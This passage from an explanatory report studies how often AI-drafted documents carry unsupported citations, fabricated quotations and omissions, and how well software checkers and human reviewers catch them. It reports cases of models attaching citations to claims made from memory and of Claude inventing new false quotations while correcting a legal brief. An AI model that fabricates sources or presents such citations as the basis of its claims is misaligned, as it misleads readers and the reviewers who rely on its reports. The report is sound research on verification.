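Other measurements are more favourable. Agnoli and colleagues mention an evaluation of AI Overviews that used the same program and found 67% of statements supported, and a study of simpler, non-medical questions that found only 11% of claims unsupported. The second study used easier questions and a different judge, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects better citations. In the test of models on Colombian law, just over half the citations were correct. Whether citations support the claims evidently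 depends on the subject and the judge, but in none of these tests could a reader safely assume that they did.

### How long reports lose their citations

Policy staff may prefer a "deep research" system, in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research requests. It compared a sample of each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, the agent that assembles the final report made a mistake in 30.9% of its sampled sentences. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the figure was 92.5%.

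Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations, not fabrications. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% arose when this last agent assembled the text. In about 31% of those cases, nothing the agent had received fully supported the sentence. In the rest, the agent had suitable material but cited too few of its sources, cited none, or relied on notes that lacked citations. A sentence can be true and still fail a support check if its citation was lost between agents.

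An LLM judge made these classifications. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences, so the split between fabrications and citation mistakes is approximate.

### Whether the model used the source

Suppose the care-home file also contains a study showing that handrails prevent falls. The model makes that claim from memory, then searches the file and attaches the study. The source exists and supports the sentence, but the model didn't use it to write the sentence. Readers can still rely on the study as evidence.

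A search that starts from a finished conclusion tends to return sources that agree with it. If one study found that handrails made a difference and three others found that they didn't, a model that had read all four before writing might have written a more careful sentence. Deloitte's Australian report shows a cruder risk, since staff used AI to complete the citations for a text that was already written.

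Software can easily attach citations in this way. In an experiment on trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025) had ChatGPT answer a question without sources, searched Google for the text of its answer, and showed participants the top results as the answer's citations. The participants saw an ordinary cited answer, with no sign that ChatGPT had written it without using those pages.

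Whether commercial products do this is harder to establish. Agnoli and colleagues used doctors' grading criteria for each health question to score overviews for accuracy and completeness. An overview's score was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations 39.2%. Google's model may write largely from memory and attach sources later, or the sources may be incomplete or out of date. The researchers say they can't distinguish these explanations without comparing answers written with and without retrieval.

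A list of citations may also omit pages that shaped an AI system's answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a full record of what it retrieved.

Outsiders can't settle the question from the finished text, but a system's records help. Hirsch and colleagues had a language model find every passage in an agent's input that supported a given sentence. They then removed the passages from sources the sentence didn't cite and tested whether the rest still supported it. If they didn't, the sentence needed support from sources it hadn't cited. This test shows only which passages could have supplied the sentence, since the fact may have come from the model's training instead. A stronger test would remove the source, run the model again and check whether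 it still wrote the same thing.

### Citing an exact passage

A citation to a 90-page report leaves the reader to find the relevant line. Some systems instead cite an exact passage for each sentence. The model selects the passage, and the software shows it beside the sentence. The software can also search the source for the quoted words and reject the citation if they aren't there.

This exact match guarantees only that the words appear in the stored copy of the source. An entailment check or a person must determine whether they support the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues applied both tests to the passages their own judge extracted. Each passage had to appear word for word in the input, and the passages together had to support the sentence. If either test failed, the judge tried again, and the researchers discarded cases that kept failing.

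An exact passage can still mislead if it leaves out its context. Suppose the care-home file says, "The manager denied that staff had ignored the alarm." Quoting only "staff had ignored the alarm" reverses the meaning. Hirsch and colleagues found that missing context made 3.8% of the extracted passages misleading in AI-Q and 6.4% in another system, MS-Agent.

AI-Q's summaries of several documents had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences, so copying was far safer for that system. But MS-Agent's summaries of single documents had mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences, a lower rate than in its extracted passages. Combining several documents therefore seems to cause more mistakes than paraphrasing does.

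Hirsch and colleagues also tried giving the final agent original passages instead of another agent's notes, while telling it not to use uncited information. Together, these changes raised citation recall by 5% and citation precision by 3% to 7%, with no loss in report quality. These gains are modest, and for institutional documents the larger benefit is probably that reviewers can compare a sentence with a few quoted lines instead of a whole report, although they still need to read the surrounding text when the point matters.

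### Citations and readers' trust

Citations make readers trust an answer more, even when the citations are worthless. In the largest experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of American adults, Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw answers without references, some saw answers with valid links, and others saw answers with links that were broken, invalid or invented. Participants rated each answer on qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

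Links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people without a college degree. However, only three of the nine topics showed a clear increase when analyzed separately: inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI.

Ding and colleagues found that readers do notice some bad citations. Their 303 participants asked their own questions and rated each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Citations raised the rating by 0.39 points, but the rating was 0.27 points lower if the citations were random ones taken from other people's questions. Random citations added only about 0.13 points compared with none, which could be chance. They often had nothing to do with the question, whereas Li and Aral's invalid links looked more plausible, which may explain the different results. A fabricated footnote in a report is more like Li and Aral's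 links.

Votes on AI answers show the same pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses a website where people compare answers from AI search tools. Irrelevant citations increased an answer's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones did (statistical weights of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

People judging answers to scientific questions may be more discerning. *SciArena* (2025), which used a similar platform, found that voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed those votes and found a slight preference for answers with fewer but more varied citations. These voters chose to take part in a test of scientific answers, so they probably read sources more critically than most people who receive a report.

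### How often readers open the sources

Few people open the sources cited in an ordinary AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to search pages with an AI Overview. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, when some of the sources may have changed. Many of these searches were presumably casual, and someone who relies on a report for a decision has more reason to open its sources.

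Even when Ding and colleagues asked people to judge how trustworthy answers were, participants checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them. A check meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which doesn't require reading the source. People who checked gave lower trust ratings, perhaps because they were already suspicious. But those who checked a random citation didn't trust the next answers any less.

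Researchers who use specialist tools click links more often, but still not much. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users clicked a link in at least 15% of reports from one scientific tool. For another tool, the average click rate was 5.5% for reports that an LLM judge rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality, so the reports most in need of checking got slightly fewer clicks.

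The layout of a page can change how often people look at sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with a chatbot that presented its sources in different ways. People who saw the sources in a sidebar or at the foot of the answer looked at the source cards about 33 and 26 times on average, respectively, far more than people who had to hover over a link or expand a section. However, they cited about as many sources in their essays as the other groups did, and looking at a source card is much less work than reading the source.

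## How well can software check the claims in a draft?

A reference checker can tell whether a cited work exists, but many sentences in a police report or a clinical note cite nothing. Software can still compare these sentences with the source record, usually one claim at a time. Suppose the care-home review says, "The home recorded fourteen falls, nine of them with one carer on duty, and replaced its handrails in May."

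1. A language model splits the sentence into claims that make sense alone. Here there are three: the home recorded fourteen falls, nine falls happened with one carer on duty, and the home replaced its handrails in May.
2. A search program finds the passages in the file that best match each claim. For the first two, it should return the incident log.
3. An entailment check compares each claim with its passages and returns a verdict of supported, contradicted or not enough evidence. The log supports the first two claims, and nothing in the file mentions handrails.
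4. The software rewrites or deletes the claims that fail, or marks them for a person.

A mistake at any step can make the result wrong. Nobody can check "it has since halved" unless the first step replaces "it" with "the number of falls". If the search returns the previous year's log, the entailment check may reject a correct figure.

Designers must also decide what the software should do with a claim when there isn't enough evidence to judge it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system that rewrites only contradicted claims and accepts the rest. That rule would leave the invented safety briefing of 3 March in the draft, because no document in the file denies that it took place.

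The procedure grew out of tools for scoring language models. FActScore (2023) split machine-written biographies into single claims and measured the share that was correct. SAFE (2024) did the same for other long answers, using web searches to find evidence. MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at the entailment check, which made checking every claim much cheaper.

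### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Software can also check a claim without a source record by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. SelfCheckGPT introduced this method for language models in 2023. The method would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday.

The method misses any error that the model repeats. If the training text contained an outdated figure many times, the model may give that figure every time. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with SimpleQA, models abstained whenever two answers disagreed, yet between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers remained. Masimov and colleagues found the same wrong heart-rate threshold, 175 beats a minute instead of 170, in two different answers.

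Repeated drafts can also agree on an error in the record itself, such as the frog in the Utah police report.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

The main public test of entailment checks is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a source document. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

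In November 2026 Hobbs and Hinson reported that their company's product, GauntletScore, scored 79.51% on 29,320 claims, about the same as the best published score of 79.45%. Random guessing scores 50%.

GauntletScore checks each claim with two models from different companies and adds a third unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. It counts a claim as contradicted only when two models agree that it is. The first two models scored 77.9% and 77.3% alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the third scored 79.6% alone and the whole system scored 80.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining models added little accuracy over the best single model, but the system also stores the evidence behind each verdict for a reviewer to inspect.

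Hobbs and Hinson were testing their own product, but they fixed its design before the test, ran the test once and released every prediction. The bigger limitation is that accuracy depends on the material. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, neither GauntletScore nor any of the six leading rivals exceeded 61%. On summaries of full news articles, GauntletScore scored 76% and those rivals scored between 64% and 68%.

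Ready-made checkers can fail on long technical documents. For *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into human-written reviews of AI research papers, then tested whether four checkers could identify the altered reviews. The results were close to random. Checking single sentences worked better, and one language model that was given relevant passages and worked examples was right 82% of the time. Reviews mix facts with opinions, and the evidence for one remark may be spread across several parts of the paper. Many policy documents have both features.

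### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 4 are fabricated, and a checker has a 90% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate. On average it finds 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 fabrications and wrongly flags 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 correct claims. The share of flags that are right is

3.6 / (3.6 + 9.8) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three quarters of the flags are false, even though the checker judges about 95% of the claims correctly. This happens because the report has 49 times as many correct claims as fabricated ones. If 40 of the 200 claims were fabricated, the same checker would find 36 and wrongly flag 8, so 82% of its flags would be right.

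The checker still saves work, since a reviewer can examine about 13 claims instead of 200. But if its misses are independent, it catches all four fabrications only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims would miss at least one in about a third of such reports.

Those rates are generous compared with the results in GauntletScore, where the first two models each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of supported ones. A checker with GauntletScore's rates would find 2.7 of the 4 fabrications and wrongly flag about 22 correct claims, so only 11% of its flags would be right. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false flags take up an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker.

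Adding a second checker might solve this problem. The table assumes that both checkers have the original 90% and 5% rates and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Fabrications found, of 4 | Correct claims flagged, of 196 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27% |
| Flag if both object | 3.2 | 0.5 | 87% |
| Flag if either objects | 4.0 | 19.1 | 17% |

If software checkers made mistakes independently, flagging a claim only when they agree would remove nearly all the false flags and catch only slightly fewer errors. Real checkers tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice.

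### What happens when software corrects the errors

Masimov and colleagues tracked claims from the first answer through checking and correction. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease without sources. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages from European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the contradicted claims and the software checked the new answer, for up to three rounds of rewriting and checking. The experiment tested four ways of searching the guidelines, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

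The researchers examined all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones they classed as genuine errors.

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A genuine error | 284 |
| Correct, and wrongly flagged | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the checker's flags were correct, so its error count was about twice the number of real errors it had found.

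After the corrections, only 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still had a flagged claim that was wrong. Those answers contained 49 errors, down 83% from 284 before the corrections. Masimov and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers.

The correction step introduced 17 of the 49. When the checker flags a correct claim, the rewriting model has to change something that was already right. Of 75 distinct claims the checker flagged by mistake, 15 were wrong after rewriting.

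The 1.7% also leaves out errors that the checker accepted. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdicts and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. If that estimate is right, the first pass caught 284 of roughly 736 errors, or 39%, though the range allows for a catch rate anywhere from 23% to 75%. One doctor made all these judgments. The checking model is also old and cheap, and a better one may perform much better.

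Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times, because a single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. But each run apparently began with a newly written answer, so some of the errors that a run "missed" may not have been in that answer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran models three times on unchanged papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. Rerunning the same checker on a finished report will therefore probably help less than the cardiology figures suggest.

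Most of the genuine errors were small distortions. Of 59 distinct errors, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold, and only 6 were citations to a part of the guideline that didn't contain the claim. Ordinary code that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source could catch many of the wrong numbers without another language model.

### When the writer and the checker share their errors

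The Louisiana lawyer relied on Claude to correct its own false quotations, but the corrected brief contained new ones.

Judge Edwards (2026) explains in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* how he discovered the new errors. The brief said that courts uniformly exclude evidence of earlier settlements or verdicts, and cited an appeal decision. He read the decision and found nothing about either, and the cited page was about sanctions. He therefore checked the other citations and found seven false quotations in all.

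The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes the judge's later order, which calls the lawyer's trust in Claude to repair the brief "difficult to fathom". The judge fined the lawyer US$1,000 and, according to The Straits Times, sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The lawyer has promised that a person with a law degree will check every quotation and citation before he files another brief.

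Telling a model that a quotation is false doesn't give it the correct wording. If Claude had no copy of the decisions, it could only generate another plausible quotation. The lawyer should have supplied the text of each decision and checked the new draft against it.

Two of the seven quotations apparently differed from the real text by only one word. One had "policy" instead of "purpose", and the other had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". An entailment check might well accept both, because the meaning hardly changes. A program that searched the decisions for the exact words would have rejected all seven.

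A second model may not share all of the first one's mistakes, but its judgments aren't fully independent. Masimov and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge the same claims as GPT-4.1-mini, using the same passages. GPT-5.4 objected to only 11 of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted (4%), but to 113 of the 235 correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly flagged (48%). Both models come from OpenAI and saw the same evidence, so a passage that misled one could easily mislead the other. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, which is another reason it might overlook their errors.

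Disagreement between checkers can still help a reviewer decide which claims to read first. In the doctor's sample of accepted claims, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. These numbers are small, but starting with the disputed claims takes little extra effort.

### Errors planted in psychology papers

Litvak tested whether AI systems can find errors in a document without a separate source to compare it with. He planted 10 errors in each of 10 published psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important passages. He then gave the papers to general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial review tools.

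The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Models therefore differ enough in the errors they catch to make a second one useful, even though their mistakes overlap.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to find its 71 errors. The 11 systems in his results wrote 3,641 comments in total, or more than 360 per paper. Many of these must be duplicates, and some probably identify real flaws in the original papers, but an editor would have to read them to find out.

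The catch rates also depend on how hard Litvak made the errors to find. The models found his first set too easily, so he replaced them with subtler errors. An LLM judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and he checked only some of its decisions by hand. The 71 figure is useful for comparing systems on these papers, but it doesn't predict what share of errors GPT-5.5 would find in a real report.

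All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had left out inconvenient results.

### Why LLM judges overlook omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues measured this weakness with clinical notes. They needed notes that they knew were missing one particular fact, but every clinician-written note they audited had errors or gaps. So they had a language model list the facts in each consultation transcript, had other models audit the list, and used it to repair the clinician's note.

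They then paired each repaired note with flawed copies that differed by one planted error. The main test had 495 pairs from 112 consultations. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 293 pairs and contained an added or altered one in the other 202. An LLM judge assessed each note against the transcript, and the researchers counted how often it gave the flawed copy the worse score. Ties counted as half, so a judge that guessed would score 0.50.

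Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge. They varied whether it looked for missing facts as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a mark out of 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

A hospital doesn't have an error-free copy of each note to compare it with, so the researchers also measured how often the judges flagged notes shown on their own. The judge version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Versions that gave a yes-or-no answer on both accuracy and completeness flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

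Better instructions didn't solve the problem. Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from one judge's prompt did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions doubled that judge's catch rate from 13% to 26%, but it still wrongly flagged 12% of clean notes. The researchers also had a program rewrite the prompts, but the improvements disappeared on new consultations.

Their explanation is that a judge can point to a false sentence in a note, but an omission leaves it nothing to point to. If so, giving the judge a specific fact to look for should help. They tested two methods that begin with a list of the facts in the transcript:

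- In the first, one model lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes doubtful ones and grades their importance, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The software flags the note if a critical fact is missing.
- In the second, a single prompt tells one model to list the facts and check them itself, with extra room for reasoning.

| Method | Score on added or altered content | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
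|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, each fact checked | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with list | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods recovered part of the loss, but even the better one missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. The first costs $0.45 a note and identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can look for "clindamycin allergy" instead of rereading everything. The second costs about $0.05 a note but gives only a score. The first is poor at spotting fabrications, because adding an invented sentence doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A hospital that used it would need a separate check for false statements.

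The list alone accounted for only part of the benefit. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall rating, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Checking the facts one by one gave 0.79 on the same notes. An overall rating tends to hide a single gap, because a note missing one of 38 facts is still about 97% complete.

Neither method reliably caught cases where a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the first method flagged none and the second flagged 4. A doctor who reads the whole note may still find the fact, but one who looks only under the usual heading could miss it.

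The constructed notes were also easier to check than real ones. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes from their scribe census. The first method flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of notes with no confirmed error. The second flagged 85% and 44% of the same groups, and resetting its threshold lowered those rates to 32% and 5%. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold on its own notes before relying on either method. Some of the flagged notes with no confirmed error may contain real omissions that the census missed.

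The ordinary judges ran without extended reasoning. When one was allowed to use it, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but the scores on added content rose too, so the gap remained. Judges built on a Gemini model showed the same gap, although one flagged about 20% of notes with an omission while wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of clean notes. The weakness appears to be general, but its severity depends on the model. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors missed omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be peculiar to software.

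For a repeated document such as the housing report, the approved table of facts could serve as the checklist, but only for facts already entered in it. To catch a missing item like the contractor's email, someone has to build the list from the whole file.

### How the checker changes the error rate

A published error rate depends on the checker as well as the drafts. In the scribe census, the rate depended heavily on whether the reviewing models had strict or lenient instructions, and it also varied by model. When Fox and colleagues kept the strict instructions and used one model at a time, one model found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes and a model from another company found them in 54.8%.

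The choice of instructions can even change which product looks better. Under the strict instructions, the reviewers confirmed 4.5 times as large a share of suspected errors for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instructions, the share was only 1.2 times as large, and the second and third products swapped places.

The reviewing models also confirmed some kinds of error more often than others, upholding 32% of suspected wrong doses but only 6% of suspected omissions. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in audits by human reviewers. Differences between the products may explain some of that gap, but omissions will also seem less common when the checker seldom confirms them.

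A short calculation shows how misleading an uncorrected rate can be. If a share *p* of claims is fabricated, and the checker has catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of claims it flags is

*m* = *c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

In the report with 4 fabrications among 200 claims, the true fabrication rate is 2%, but the checker flags 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7% of the claims. If the organisation switches to a drafting tool that fabricates half as often, the true rate falls to 1%, but the checker still flags 5.9%, which makes the improvement look much smaller than it is.

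Anyone who knows the checker's two error rates can work backwards:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 2%. The calculation works only if the two rates come from similar documents, and the tests on real clinical notes show how much the rates can change. An organisation comparing drafting tools should therefore run them all on the same records, use one checker with the same instructions, and have people examine random samples of the flagged and accepted claims.

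## How often do human reviewers catch fabrications, and why do they miss them?

Verification software misses some fabrications and flags many correct claims, so a person still has to decide what stays in a document. To measure how well people do this, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and counted how many the doctors reviewing them corrected. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors.

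The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports on a simulation with 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply the doctor could edit before sending. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the replies. One had a typo in a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

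Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unedited.

These numbers also show that reviewers can edit a draft without catching its errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, but at most 9 sent the reply unedited, so at least 4 edited each faulty reply and left the error in. Edits like these would count as review under Draft One's optional rule that officers must change a share of the words.

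Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use, which is unsurprising because someone who misses an error has no reason to think less of the tool.

Five of the 20 doctors recognised the child's condition, but with a sample this small, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Also, none of the four errors was clearly a fabricated fact. A doctor could in principle have spotted them from the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge, but couldn't tell from medical knowledge alone that a patient never had the examination described in a note.

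### Other measurements of human review

Fox and colleagues collected the other published figures for comparison with their LLM judges. The figures closest to measuring how often people catch fabrications come from MEDEC, a test made of clinical texts, some of which contain false statements. Two doctors who judged whether each text contained an error were right 81% and 69% of the time. These figures measure accuracy, which can differ greatly from the share of errors caught. If half the texts contained an error, a doctor who passed every correct text but caught only 38% of the errors would still be right 69% of the time.

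Doctors vary widely in how well they notice missing material. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual scores ranging from 42% to 92%. Fox and colleagues consider this task easier than noticing that a whole fact is missing.

In *CARE*, Bedi and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians medical documents with AI-generated summaries and asked them to highlight important source sentences that the summaries had left out. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions with the source beside them, and call the figure an optimistic upper bound. The clinicians knew they were looking for omissions and, without software flags, highlighted about 33 sentences per review, which is a more thorough search than a busy doctor signing a note is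 likely to make.

Reviewers may also notice a discrepancy and decide that it isn't an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten outside clinicians judged whether an automated checker's flags were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. In another study, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians probably missed some errors, and the software was probably too strict in some cases. Companies that sell AI products wrote both studies.

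### Police supervisors who doubted reports but approved them

The best evidence on formal sign-off comes from a study of police supervisors. Adams and colleagues recruited 92 supervisors who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. The supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which reports involved AI. Officers had written 20 of the 80 reports with the AI tool Draft One, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation.

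The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate. Adams estimates that AI assistance lowered a report's accuracy rating from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Yet the supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group. When asked which reports involved AI, they did no better than chance, so prejudice against machine-written text can't explain the lower ratings.

The supervisors approved 22% of the reports and sent back the rest. This approval rate matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt. The supervisors were evidently willing to reject reports, but their doubts about the accuracy of the AI-assisted ones didn't lead them to reject those more often.

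The ACLU's article describes the result as somewhat reassuring, because experienced managers seem to recognise that the AI-assisted reports are less accurate. Adams and colleagues are more worried. Draft One's reports leave out anything that nobody said aloud, and the supervisors rated them as less complete but approved them anyway. I find Adams and colleagues' reading more persuasive, because a low rating doesn't protect anyone if the report still goes into the case file.

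However, the difference in accuracy ratings was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.038). The trial found no overall difference in quality, although AI-assisted reports scored lower on each of the six separate qualities. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 88 concerned AI-assisted reports, so the trial could easily have missed a true difference of up to ten percentage points in approval. It also measured how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how many fabrications they caught.

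### How much people say they check

Reviewers in a laboratory have to look at every draft, but staff at work can skip some. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a large Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used generative AI (mostly ChatGPT) for clinical documents at least once a week, mainly for discharge summaries and letters to other doctors. They reported checking an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line.

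Almost two thirds of these users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. They reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among users who had never found one. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors. Users with more trust in the tools checked less, and the survey can't show which caused which.

The unchecked 30% isn't all due to negligence, since someone may reasonably read a discharge summary closely and skim the translation of a routine letter. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, and checking line by line can mean reading for sense without opening the patient's record.

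The table compares the measurements of reviewers and shows how closely each one tests for fabricated facts.

| Reviewers | What they had to notice | Result | Relevance to fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors | A misspelled medicine, outdated advice and two overlooked emergencies | Caught about a third | Indirect, since none was clearly an invented detail |
| Two doctors | False statements in clinical texts | Right about 81% and 69% of texts | Closest, but not a catch rate |
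| Clinicians with the source document | Missing facts | Caught 50.4% | Omissions only |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words | Caught 42% to 92% | Omissions only |
| 92 police supervisors | Weaknesses in real reports | Lower accuracy ratings, same approval rate | No catch rate |

None of these experiments measured how often reviewers catch an invented source, quotation or event in a formal document. The nearest real-world figure is from the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which found that only about 15% of the false references in biology preprints were gone by the time a journal published the paper. But peer reviewers don't normally look up references, so this figure mostly reflects people who weren't checking. A catch rate of 30% is a reasonable working assumption for a busy reviewer, though nobody has established it for fabricated facts.

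### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias can override even a skill that the reviewer clearly has. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

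When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. All of them had the source, the image itself, in front of them, but that alone didn't protect them from wrong suggestions. However, rating an image is a different task from checking a report, and the researchers had made up the suggestions.

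In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to document review. They had 2,784 Americans extract greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. Each participant worked through ten tables, each with a suggested figure that supposedly came from an AI system. A wrong suggestion resembles a fabricated figure in a report, except that participants had the table with the right number in front of them.

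The researchers randomly varied three conditions:

- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who flagged an error either did or did not have to supply a correction.
- Some participants could earn a bonus for good performance.

Having to supply a correction made people more likely to accept wrong figures. It seems some participants let errors stand to avoid the extra work, or at least looked less hard for them. The bonus had no consistent effect.

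Attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who favoured automation. Beck and colleagues measured scepticism but didn't try to change it, so this doesn't show that scepticism itself improves checking, and sceptics may just be more careful.

To explain such results, Beck and colleagues borrow from research on survey coding, in which one person checks the category another has assigned to an answer. Checkers save effort by accepting the existing category and rely on rules of thumb, such as their first impression of the coder's competence. They are also more lenient towards a source they like or find familiar, and they assume there is some logic behind the existing category, even if it is a random mistake. A person reviewing an AI draft is in much the same position,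 because the draft supplies an answer before the reviewer has formed one.

### Long runs of correct text

Biro and colleagues also suggest that the doctors' attention may have dropped as they worked, because most of the drafts were fine. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and 18 messages is a short session compared with a day of signing notes.

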